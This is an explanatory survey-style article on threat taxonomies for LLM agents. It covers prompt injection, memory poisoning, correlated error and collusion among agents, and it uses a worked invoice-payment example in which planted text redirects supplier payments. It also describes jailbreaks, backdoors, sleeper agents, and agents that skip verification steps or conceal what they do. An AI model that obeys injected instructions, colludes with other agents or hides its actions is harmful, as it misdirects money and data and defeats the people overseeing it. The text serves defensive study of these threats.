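# Threat taxonomies for LLM agents: prompt injection, memory poisoning and collusive failure

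## How language-model agents work and where they can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its situation and chooses an action, the program carries out the action through software tools, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use these agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. An agent can do kinds of harm that a plain chatbot cannot, because it can take actions such as deleting files or transferring money.

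A threat taxonomy for LLM agents classifies the ways outsiders can attack these systems and the ways the systems can fail without an attack. Three categories recur. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. Memory poisoning causes an agent to store false or harmful content that influences it in later sessions. Collusive failure is a loose term for several agents failing together. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust, risk and security management for groups of agents, puts all three in one taxonomy. Each depends on ordinary details of how the system is built, namely which text reaches the model, what the program stores, and what the agents pass to one another.

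### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the local machine and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool with specific arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request.

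Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents, follows a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first asks to run the tests, and the output shows three failures. It then asks to read two files. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes, and its fourth response is plain text reporting the fix. The user named a file and a goal, and the rest of the route came out of the tool results. (Published figures on "turns" need care: OpenAI counts everything from the user's message to the final reply as one turn, while Anthropic counts each round trip to the tools, so the same job is one turn or four.)

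A model's context window is the text it can read at one time, including instructions, user messages, tool results and retrieved memories. The model keeps nothing between requests, so Codex resends the whole conversation each time, and anything missing from the window doesn't affect the next decision. The window's maximum size is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may fill the window. The program then replaces the long history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the program inserts with every request.

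A model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Codex labels items in its initial prompt with roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of priority), but a role only indicates how much weight the content should get. Models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, and prompt injection exploits this.

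*A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a tool can gather outside information or carry out the agent's decisions. A web search exposes the agent to other people's text, and a bad decision can lose money if the agent has a payment tool. Operators can restrict both kinds of tool. In Anthropic's kit, they can approve some tools in advance, block others, and run their own checks before a tool executes. Those checks run in the surrounding program, outside the context window, so text in the window cannot rewrite them, though it can still influence the request being checked. Some restrictions also don't cover every tool. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but tools that the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

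### What an agent remembers

Short-term memory is the record of the current session, which most designs keep in the context window. Long-term memory is stored text that outlasts a session and goes back into the window later. Both terms come from psychology, and *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that look up building data, treats them as engineering analogies. That caution is sensible because an agent's "memories" are mostly files and database entries, which anyone with write access can change.

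*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) divides long-term memory into the usual three kinds. Semantic memory holds facts, episodic memory holds past experiences, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, illustrates them with a customer-service agent that handles returned goods. Each return is an episode. After hundreds of returns, the agent may condense them into a fact, such as that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement. A stored script for processing a return is a procedure. To get from episodes to a general rule, the agent relies on either developer-written conditions or periodic summaries by the model, and Du calls both fragile and hard to validate. Presumably an attacker who supplies enough of the episodes can influence the rule.

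The three kinds of memory carry different risks. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* rates writing to procedural memory as significantly riskier than writing to the other two, because a new procedure can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes that framework for lacking separate rules for how facts and experiences age. It proposes that a fact should stand until newer evidence supersedes it, while an experience should fade unless it develops into a lasting pattern. If builders adopt this proposal, a false entry will do the most damage when the agent stores it as a fact, because it won't fade with time.

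A long-term store soon grows larger than the context window, so the program has to select entries, a step called retrieval. A common method converts every entry into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The program converts the current request in the same way and copies the nearest few entries into the window. The most similar entries are not always the most useful. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question at all. Similarity also doesn't indicate whether an entry is true, since a false entry about the right subject matches as well as a true one.

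Du writes the whole cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first, the model π produces an action *a* at step *t* from the new input *x*, the entries that the retrieval function *R* finds in memory *M*, and the current goals *g*. In the second, an update function *U* computes the next memory state from the old one, the input, the action, feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. Each action therefore depends on memory and also helps update it. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

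Developers accept this risk because memory helps agents complete tasks. Du cites a result from MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks that span several sessions. Task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when agents had only a long context window in place of an active memory.

### Several agents together

Many systems divide the work among agents with different roles, such as a planner, a coder and an analyst. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and describes the recurring arrangements.

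In a hierarchy, a coordinator splits a task, hands the parts to worker agents and assembles their results. This allows central control over what each agent may do, but an attacker who takes control of the coordinator reaches every worker. Workers can also influence the coordinator through the results they return. In Anthropic's kit, a worker starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response, so the coordinator receives a conclusion without the documents behind it.

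In a pipeline, agents work in fixed stages, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input. The handoffs between stages are natural places to check for mistakes and planted instructions. Without a check, later agents inherit any that entered earlier and may amplify them.

Peer agents work without a lasting coordinator. They criticise one another's answers, debate or vote. This helps when their errors are independent, but much less when they share a blind spot. A few malicious participants may also be able to steer the result. In some systems, the agents taking part and the connections between them change while the task runs, which makes it harder to establish afterwards who authorised what.

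None of these arrangements is safest against every attack. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments. In one, an attacker altered messages between agents, and chains of agents were particularly vulnerable. In the other, which measured leaks of private data, chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less. The results do not conflict, because the two studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different harms. Agents in any arrangement may also share a store of notes, and then a false entry can reach agents that had no contact with the attacker.

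### A running example: paying supplier invoices

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. They form a pipeline and share one notes file, which persists from month to month.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Emails and invoices from suppliers; the notes file | Extract amounts and bank details; write to the notes file |
| Checker | The reader's extract; purchase orders; the notes file | Approve or reject an invoice; write to the notes file |
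| Payer | Approved invoices; the notes file | Send money through the company's bank |

The notes file contains all three kinds of long-term memory: suppliers' account numbers, records of past disputes and a routine for handling late invoices. The reader, which processes text from outsiders, cannot make payments. The payer can, and although it never opens invoices, it reads the notes.

The system could suffer prompt injection if an invoice contained a line telling the software to replace the supplier's bank account, and the reader obeyed. It could suffer memory poisoning if the reader stored a false note that the supplier had changed banks, and the payer kept sending money to the wrong account long after the original invoice was gone. It could suffer collusive failure if the reader misread an amount and the checker, which runs on the same model, made the same mistake and approved it, or if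 the two coordinated to get a payment past the company's rules.

Correlated error is different from collusion. In correlated error, several agents make or accept the same mistake because they share a model, a source or a premise, with no intent to mislead. In collusion, two or more agents coordinate towards an end that conflicts with the instructions or interests they are meant to serve. Baek and colleagues also separate colluding agents from independent model error, because adversarial participants can exploit the coordination mechanism itself.

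### Threats, attacks and failures

A vulnerability is a weakness that makes harm possible. In the invoice system, one vulnerability is that the payer accepts bank details from the notes file without confirming them with anyone. A threat is a possible source of harm, such as a fraudster who can email invoices to the company. An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause that harm, such as sending a fraudulent invoice, even if the checker rejects it. A failure is any case in which the system does not do what it should, such as misreading a decimal point, whether or not an attack caused it.

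A trust boundary is a point where information or authority passes between parties that should not fully trust each other. Baek and colleagues place the main ones between an agent and four things: humans, other agents, tools and services, and the environment. The supplier's email crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the reader. The notes file also crosses one when it reaches the payer, but this crossing is easier to overlook because the file belongs to the company.

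Security concerns how a system behaves when an adversary is present. Trustworthiness is broader and means that the system behaves as it should with or without an adversary. Yu and colleagues divide it into safety, privacy, truthfulness, fairness and robustness, several of which apply in both hostile and ordinary conditions. Raza and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness from trust, which is a user's willingness to rely on the system. A finance department may trust its agents a great deal after a year without incident, even if no one tried to cheat them during that year.

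Experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. The rate means little without the goal. Baek and colleagues found that some benchmarks count an attack as successful when the model produces forbidden text, and others when it picks a malicious tool, discloses information or completes a harmful task. They propose separating three levels. Model compromise means that hostile content changed the model's response, as when the reader's extract shows the fraudster's account number. Agent compromise means that the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action changed, as when the payer prepares a transfer to that account. System impact means a verifiable change that is unauthorised, harmful or persistent, as when the money has left or the false account number is now in the notes. An attack that achieves model compromise 60% of the time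 might achieve system impact far less often, because the checker or the bank may stop it.

### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy organizes the list of things that might go wrong with the company's invoice system and shows testers what nobody has tried. When Baek and colleagues classified 22 attack studies with public code or data under their own taxonomy, 16 concerned single agents. A company with three agents and a shared file would therefore find less published evidence about its setup than the volume of research suggests.

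It also helps to decide where a defence belongs and who is responsible for it. A filter for hostile text goes in front of the reader, and a rule that new bank details need a phone call goes in front of the payer. Whoever maintains the notes file is responsible for restricting who may write to it. A shared vocabulary also makes it possible to compare incidents. Two companies may lose the same sum to the same kind of fraud, one because an invoice redirected its agent that morning and the other because a two-month-old note did. The first company can end its problem by deleting the invoice, but the second has to search its memory store and work out which payments relied on the note.

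An attack is hard to classify when it passes through several parts of a system. A fraudster's account number can enter through an injected instruction, persist as a poisoned note and reach the bank because the checker accepted the reader's output. A taxonomy that allows one label per incident can classify this attack by its entry point, by where the damage occurred or by its consequence, but not by all three. Baek and colleagues allow several labels for this reason, and the published taxonomies differ mainly in which of the three they put first.

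## How surveys and security bodies classify the threats

The published taxonomies start from different questions. Raza and colleagues ask what kind of risk a system faces, while Yu and colleagues ask which component an attack exploits. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent system into layers and adds a scale for the delay between an attack and its harm. Baek and colleagues describe each threat on four dimensions at once. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, follow the route of an attack through a group of agents. (SoK is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research.)

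Practitioners also work from shorter lists, including two from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduced the list for agents in December 2025. In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its older list, which covers LLM applications in general.

| Scheme | Dividing question | Categories | Place of the three risks |
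|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | What kind of risk is it? | Adversarial attacks; data leakage; agent collusion and mode collapse; emergent behaviours | Prompt injection is an adversarial attack. Memory poisoning has no class. Collusive failure falls under agent collusion. |
| Yu and colleagues | Which component does the attack exploit? | Language model, memory, tools; other agents, environment, users | Prompt injection appears under the model and under tools, memory poisoning under memory, and attacks by cooperating agents under other agents. |
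| Chu | Which layer does it target, and how long until the harm? | Seven layers, four classes of delay | Indirect prompt injection belongs to the tool layer, memory poisoning to the memory layer and collusion to the coordination layer. |
| Baek and colleagues | What does it affect, through which boundary, with what violation, and where have researchers tested it? | 32 threat families with labels on four dimensions | Prompt injection and memory poisoning each touch more than one family. Collusion has its own. |
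| Yang and colleagues | How does an attacker's influence become a failure of the whole system? | Four starting positions, six interfaces, seven risks | Prompt injection is a way in, and stored content is a stage on the route. Collusion and shared error both count as loss of independence. |
| OWASP list for agents | Which risks should builders address first? | Ten entries | Prompt injection falls under goal hijack. Memory poisoning has an entry. Collusion has none. |
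| OWASP list for LLM applications | The same, for any LLM application | Ten ranked entries | Prompt injection ranks first. Memory poisoning could fit several entries. Collusion has none. |

### Lists of named risks

Raza and colleagues searched for work published between January 2022 and May 2025, shortlisted 250 papers and kept 180. Their list of contributions promises a taxonomy that discusses prompt injection, memory poisoning, collusive failure and emergent misbehaviour. Their chapter on threats uses different headings. It lists six threats and then gives a taxonomy of four risk classes, which only partly matches the list.

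The six threats begin with autonomy abuse, in which an agent misreads its objective or carries out a harmful plan. Next come persistent memory and agent orchestration, the risk that an attacker takes over the component that assigns work to the others. The rest are badly defined or exposed goals, misuse of tools, and collusion or drift among several agents. (The accompanying diagram shows only autonomy abuse, persistent memory and orchestration.)

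In the four-class taxonomy, adversarial attacks include prompt injection, mathematically optimised inputs, and traps for the model's reasoning. Data leakage is the disclosure of private information through memory or inter-agent messages. The class "agent collusion and mode collapse" covers groups of agents that converge on a poor answer. Emergent behaviours are unplanned results of interaction, such as agents skipping a verification step to save time.

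Memory poisoning has no class of its own here. Persistent memory is one of the six threats, but Raza and colleagues attribute its contamination to prompt injection. Among the four classes, memory matters most to data leakage, which concerns the exposure of private information. Adding false information to memory does not clearly fit any of the four.

The one example of memory poisoning also has no attacker. In a customer-support system, an agent that talked to customers put sarcastic feedback into a persistent store. A second agent used the store to adjust how the system spoke to people, and the replies took on an inappropriate tone. The mechanism matches memory poisoning, since stored content changed later behaviour, but this case would need a different remedy. Keeping outsiders away from the store would not have prevented it, because the agent that wrote the bad entries had permission to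 write there.

The name "agent collusion" is misleading in a similar way, because it suggests that the agents coordinate in secret. The review uses it for correlated error, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes and prefer consensus to critical evaluation. In its example, from a group of programming agents called ChatDev, the agents approve a shared mistake without exchanging secret messages.

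Sotiropoulos and colleagues credit OWASP's list for agents to hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from companies, research institutes and the US standards agency NIST. They designed the entries in response to incidents, and their announcement names an example incident for six of the ten.

| Entry | What it covers | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts redirect an agent, for example to leak data | EchoLeak |
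| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent uses legitimate tools destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons components that an agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Natural-language input leads an agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT remote code execution |
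| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content changes behaviour long after the original interaction | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | False signals spread through automated pipelines with growing effects | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Confident explanations lead people to approve harmful actions | None |
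| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Agents conceal what they do or act on their own | Replit meltdown |

(MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.)

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say early adopters have already experienced all ten threats. The announcement gives weaker evidence for threats involving groups of agents, because it names no incident of insecure communication or cascading failures.

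The ten entries can overlap because they classify threats by different criteria. Goal hijack is defined by what changes inside the agent, supply chain by where the attack comes from, and cascading failure by what happens afterwards. One hidden instruction could redirect an agent, plant a false memory and start a cascade, so it would belong under three entries. This overlap is acceptable in a checklist, but anyone who counts incidents by entry would need a rule for such cases.

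Collusion fits none of the ten categories well. Forged messages come from an impostor, but colluding agents may be who they claim to be. A rogue agent may act alone, while collusion takes at least two. Correlated error could go under cascading failures when one agent passes its mistake to the next. But the reader and the checker in the invoice system could both misread the same amount because they run on the same model. That wouldn't be a cascading failure, because neither mistake caused the other.

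OWASP's top 10 list for LLM applications is now in its third version. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the first three entries are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than is safe. The other seven are insecure suppliers and components, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of resources, false information, exposure of context that should stay hidden, weaknesses in embeddings and the stores that hold them, and unsafe handling of a model's output.

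According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, even though relatively few incidents have been recorded. The security vendor Invicti (2026) explains that OWASP's ranking is still based mainly on a community vote, which OWASP compared with a set of actual incidents for the first time. The vote and the incidents disagreed in places. In a release by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, names excessive agency as the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

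The ranking reflects what practitioners worry about, not how often each attack occurs. Their worry may be justified even when an attack rarely appears in the records, because an incident report can show that a file leaked without showing that injected text caused the leak. Still, the low count is a reason not to cite the ranking as evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds against real companies.

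The two OWASP lists also treat memory differently. The list for agents has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning. In the list for LLM applications, Invicti reports, prompt injection now includes persistence in memory. A false note in an agent's memory might also count as data poisoning or as a weakness of the embedding store. A company that records its incidents under both lists could therefore log the same note as memory poisoning in one and prompt injection in the other.

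Other bodies' frameworks are not fully independent of OWASP's. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failure modes refers to an earlier OWASP document on agent threats. They also thank two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team for reviewing the OWASP list. Agreement between the Microsoft and OWASP schemes is therefore weak evidence that the two groups found the same threats separately. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, is another reference for practitioners. Baek and colleagues consulted it and OWASP's work for attack patterns that the academic literature may not yet cover, but only to supplement published studies.

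### Sorting threats by place in the system

Yu and colleagues sort attacks, defences and tests by component to show where a defence should go, which a list of risk names doesn't indicate. They count the "brain" (the language model), memory and tools as internal to an agent, and other agents, the environment and users as external.

The attacks on the brain are prompt injection, jailbreaks and backdoors. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to bypass its safety training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker inserts during training and later activates with a trigger. Yu and colleagues exclude attacks that fine-tune a model to break its safety training, on the grounds that attackers usually can't change an agent's internal parameters. Inserting a backdoor during training also requires changing those parameters, so it is a little odd that they include backdoors.

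Yu and colleagues divide memory threats into poisoning, privacy leakage and misuse. Poisoning targets long-term memory, whereas misuse exploits short-term memory over several turns of one conversation, for example by starting with harmless questions and gradually working towards a forbidden request. Memory poisoning has a clearer place in this scheme than in the review by Raza and colleagues. The category is broad, however. Much of the work they cite concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up passages in a collection of documents before answering. An attacker can poison such a collection even if the agent never writes a memory of its own.

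Attacks between agents are either cooperative, where malicious agents work together against the rest of the system, or infectious, where harmful content spreads from one agent to the next. Neither category includes honest agents that make the same mistake because they share a model.

Yu and colleagues offer no categories of attack for the two remaining components. They sort the work on environments by application, such as robotics, healthcare and finance. Their section on users is mostly discussion, because they found that the relevant studies overlapped with those already covered.

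Components are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues describe prompt injection both as an attack on the brain and as a way of manipulating tools, and they cite the same experiment each time. They treat Agent Smith, an attack in which an image spreads between agents, as a jailbreak of the brain and as an infectious attack, and they also cite it under memory poisoning. None of these placements is wrong, because an attack that passes through several components exploits each of them.

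Chu uses layers and proposes a test for telling them apart. Two attack surfaces count as separate layers only if each has its own trust boundary, so that an attack on one is invisible at the other without extra monitoring, and if defences that work at one don't apply at the other. This produces seven layers:

- Foundation: the model and its trained weights.
- Cognitive: the agent's goals, reasoning and plans. The agent trusts its own reasoning.
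- Memory: stored content, which the agent trusts when it comes back through retrieval.
- Tool execution: tools and their results, which the agent takes as facts about the world.
- Coordination: other agents, which it trusts because of their role or rank.
- Ecosystem: the packages, models and tool servers that developers install.
- Governance: logs, monitoring and accountability for the other six.

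Chu argues for classifying attacks by layer because attacks with the same name can need different defences. Three attacks that OWASP labels prompt injection target different layers in Chu's scheme. A string of characters that an attacker optimises to break a model's safety training targets the foundation layer, false documents in a reference collection target the memory layer, and a jailbreak that spreads between agents targets the coordination layer. A single "prompt injection defence" would probably stop at most one of them.

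Chu also notes that OWASP puts two incidents under "insecure plugin design", although they call for different defences. In one, a compromised tool server secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker. In the other, text in project files caused GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to run commands. This comparison is less current, since the category does not appear in SC Media's account of the 2026 list.

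Chu also gives a formal version of the argument. Let $R_i$ be the material in which attacks on layer $i$ take place, such as embeddings for memory or structured tool results for tool execution, and assume that no two layers share any material. Suppose a defence $d$ reads only $R_i$, while an attack $a$ puts its payload only in $R_j$, the material of a different layer. Then

$$\Pr[d \text{ detects } a] = \Pr[\text{detection without } d]$$

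The proof is that the defence receives the same input whether or not the attack takes place, so it can't distinguish between the two situations.

The argument is valid, but its assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. It assumes that the payload appears in only one layer, which is a demanding condition. Chu's example of delayed memory poisoning violates it, because the malicious instruction enters through a tool result before the agent writes it to memory. A filter on tool results could catch that attack before it reached memory. The result gives companies a reason not to rely on one filter, but it doesn't show that the filter is useless against attacks that end in another layer.

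The second scale in Chu's framework measures the delay between planting an attack and the harm it causes. In the first class, both happen within one call to the model. In the second, the attack persists for several turns but acts before the session ends. In the third, it crosses at least one session boundary through stored memory. The fourth class has no limit tied to sessions and includes dormant backdoors in the model's weights. It also includes drift, a rather different threat in which an agent's behaviour changes gradually through exposure to biased material, without any single harmful payload.

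Classifying attacks by delay as well as by layer separates cases that layers alone would group together. If the invoice reader obeys a hidden instruction and immediately sends the payer the wrong account number, the attack belongs to the first or second class. If it stores the number and the payer uses it in May, the attack belongs to the third. This matters for detection because the record of the May payment may contain nothing suspicious. Raza and colleagues call the sarcastic support system a case of memory poisoning, but it would probably count as drift here because no one planted a payload.

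Chu began with 1,634 records, reduced them to 116 papers and assigned each paper to one or more combinations of layer and delay. One person did all the coding, and Chu acknowledges that nobody measured whether a second coder would agree. Some cases look uncertain. For example, Chu's overview of the layers lists sleeper agents (models that behave normally until a trigger activates harmful behaviour) under the cognitive layer, but the chapter on that layer calls them foundation-layer attacks. Both descriptions make sense, because the trigger is in the weights and the harm appears in the plan, but they weaken the claim that the layers don't overlap.

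### Following an attack through the system

Baek and colleagues abandon the search for one correct place. From 66 studies published between 2022 and 2026, they derive a description with four parts:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the affected surface, the part of the system that an attack changes. It may be the agent's goals and current state, its reasoning and planning, its memory and knowledge, or its actions and tools. It may also be the rules that govern these, the infrastructure, the supply chain, or the oversight arrangements.

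$\mathcal{B}$ is the boundary where hostile information or authority enters or spreads. The labels cover the four main trust boundaries introduced earlier (with humans, other agents, tools and the environment), as well as those for infrastructure, suppliers and governance.

$\mathcal{P}$ is the security property that the attack violates. Four properties concern integrity: an agent should pursue its authorised goal, hold uncorrupted information, act within its permissions, and give each source only the trust it deserves. The others are oversight and accountability, confidentiality, availability, and safety, which applies to machines that act in the physical world.

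$\mathcal{A}$ is the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent, a hierarchy or a pipeline. Unlike the other parts, it describes the evidence rather than the threat, so it changes when a laboratory first tests an old attack on a pipeline, even if the attack is the same. Baek and colleagues warn that the threat may still occur in an architecture that isn't listed.

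Three experiments illustrate why one dimension isn't enough to classify these threats. AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, places hostile instructions in tool results, where they can affect an agent's reasoning. AiTM, the message-altering attack, also affects reasoning, but through the boundary between agents. MAMA, the privacy-leak experiment, involves the same boundary as AiTM but violates confidentiality instead of redirecting behaviour. Grouping threats only by surface would put AgentDojo with AiTM, while grouping them only by boundary would put AiTM with MAMA.

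If the reader in the invoice system stores a false bank account in the shared notes file and the payer relies on it, the affected surface is memory, the boundary lies between two agents, and the violated property is the integrity of stored information. For this family of threats, Baek and colleagues record tests on peer groups and on multi-agent systems whose structure they couldn't classify. They record no tests on systems they could identify as pipelines, so the company would be relying on results from other arrangements.

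Baek and colleagues sort their 32 threat families into three groups for readability: functional threats inside an agent, threats at its boundaries, and threats to the surrounding system. The groups overlap by design. Indirect prompt injection appears among the functional threats as a form of instruction hijacking, and again at the boundary with the environment as "environmental instruction injection", supported by three of the same studies. Theft of access tokens also appears in two families. The 32 families therefore represent fewer than 32 distinct threats.

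Some labels also look incomplete. Baek and colleagues write that indirect prompt injection can lead to unauthorised actions, but their row for it lists only violations of goals and of trust, not of authorisation. Their row for memory poisoning lists the boundaries with tools and with the environment, but not the one with humans. Yet Chu describes an attack called MINJA that plants memories through ordinary queries, which an attacker could send as a user. Since the labels summarise what the reviewed studies reported, a missing label may only mean that those studies didn't cover the case.

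The four labels do not show the order in which an attack moves through an agent. An attack labelled with memory, tools and reasoning could enter through a tool and end in memory, or take the opposite route. Yang and colleagues base their scheme on this order. They write an attack as $A \rightarrow I \rightarrow R$, where $A$ is the adversary's starting position, $I$ is one or more interfaces that the adversary's influence crosses, and $R$ is the resulting risk to the whole system.

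The framework applies only to systems with at least two separately addressable participants, called principals, whose outputs can affect one another. Two principals may run on the same model. The framework excludes systems whose only components are a planner and a critic inside one principal, as well as single agents with poisoned memories. The corpus has 197 works. The main analysis uses the 115 that had passed peer review or received at least ten citations, and the other 82 are used mostly to show where research is heading.

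An adversary can start in four positions: outside the system, as an authorised user, as one or more of the participating agents, or in control of shared infrastructure such as the coordinator or the memory store. Its influence then crosses some of six interfaces:

1. Admission, where a user, document or new agent enters the system.
2. Message transfer between agents.
3. State propagation, where an agent stores information that affects a later step or another agent.
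4. Authority transfer and action, where an agent delegates a task or uses a privileged tool.
5. Collective commitment, where separate outputs become a group decision.
6. Detection and intervention, where monitors observe the system and can stop it.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the notation with control-flow hijacking, an attack that exploits how a system assigns tasks. Outside text enters the system (admission), trusted agents relay it (message transfer), and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email (authority and action). Each handoff may look legitimate to the agent that receives it, so the failure becomes clear only when someone traces the final action back to the outside text.

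The seven risks are kinds of system-wide failure. Containment fails when an attacker's influence spreads beyond the agent where it entered. Independence fails when agents that should provide separate evidence depend on one another or on a common source. A group decision loses integrity when an attacker corrupts a vote or consensus, and a goal loses integrity when interaction pushes the system beyond its authorised objective. Confidentiality fails when an agent or observer gets information it shouldn't have. Authorisation fails when power passes along a chain of agents and produces effects the original permission didn't cover. Availability fails when one attack degrades the service for everyone else.

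From recurring combinations of position, interface and risk, Yang and colleagues derive eight attack paths:

| Path | How it works | Usual starting position | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition | Pieces that look acceptable separately become harmful together | Outsider or user | Corrupted group decision or authorisation failure |
| Propagation and persistence | Influence spreads and may outlast its source | Outsider or member agent | Containment failure |
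| Routing and role manipulation | An attacker changes where messages go or which agent has which role | Member agent or infrastructure | Failure of containment, group decision or authorisation |
| Coordination and manipulation | Member agents coordinate covertly or steer the group | Member agent | Loss of independence or corrupted group decision |
| Steering by peers or stored state | Other agents or shared records redirect a goal | Member agent | Goal failure |
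| Leakage between agents | Protected information passes to an unauthorised party | User, member agent or infrastructure | Confidentiality breach |
| Delegation and authority | A chain of handoffs turns hostile influence into a privileged action | Outsider or member agent | Authorisation failure |
| Interference with shared resources | An attack blocks or overloads what all the agents need | Member agent or infrastructure | Loss of availability |

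Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence for two of these paths, steering by peers and interference with shared resources. One attack may also combine several paths, for example by entering through composition, persisting in shared state and ending in a privileged action. Yang and colleagues assembled this chain from different papers and don't claim that any single study demonstrated all of it.

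Yang and colleagues also classify effects by whether the harm required several agents. They call an effect inherited if it stays much the same when the interaction is removed, amplified if interaction makes it more likely or more severe, and composition-induced if it disappears without the interaction. In the invoice system, a tester could give the payer the false account number directly. If the payer paid just as often, the weakness would be in the payer and not specific to the group.

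Collusion needs a different kind of test because it is a relation between agents, so disconnecting them also removes the collusion being studied. Yang and colleagues recommend comparisons that keep the agents connected and change something else.

This scheme classifies prompt injection by whether it stays within one agent, spreads, persists in shared state, sways a decision or gains authority, rather than as a final risk in itself. Memory poisoning falls mainly under state propagation. Collusive failure is closest to loss of independence, which Yang and colleagues define broadly to include both secret coordination and dependence on a shared model, prompt or source. They are therefore more explicit than Raza and colleagues that agreement between agents can be unreliable even when the agents haven't conspired.

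Correlated error still fits awkwardly into this taxonomy, because every path begins with an adversary. When the reader and the checker misread the same invoice, the company loses the independent check it thought it had. One of the seven risks covers that loss, but none of the four starting positions applies, because nobody attacked the company.

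## Prompt injection and the defences against it

Prompt injection always has an attacker, even if the attacker never accesses the system directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) compares a model that reads outside text to a computer running code that a stranger left in a document.

### Why the attack works

Databases once had a similar problem. Web applications used to build database commands by joining their own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type something that the database executed as a command. Programmers fixed this with prepared statements, which send the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never executes the input. The usual interface to a language model also takes a single string that mixes instructions with data. *StruQ* (2024) draws this comparison and proposes training models to accept the two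 as separate inputs.

The fix works for databases because a database follows a formal grammar. A language model follows only learned tendencies, even with role labels like those in Codex, so its training determines whether it obeys a sentence in the wrong place. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, points out that developers also can't check free-form language against a fixed format. For example, a supplier may properly request payment by Friday in an email, and no rule of grammar separates that request from one the supplier has no right to make.

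Chu traces every tool-layer attack in that survey to one cause, "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives outside content the authority that belongs to the people it works for.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who can't reach the model directly puts the text in something the model will read, such as an email, document or web page. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes the indirect form as a later, more covert variant of the direct one. The indirect form matters more for the invoice system because suppliers can send it documents but can't type commands into it.

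Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in who attacks whom. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the intentions of the model's designer, usually to get content that would be harmful to the public. In prompt injection, a third party works against the user, for example to steal files or send unauthorised emails. A model that refuses every request for dangerous information could therefore still follow an injected instruction to wire a company's money to a fraudster.

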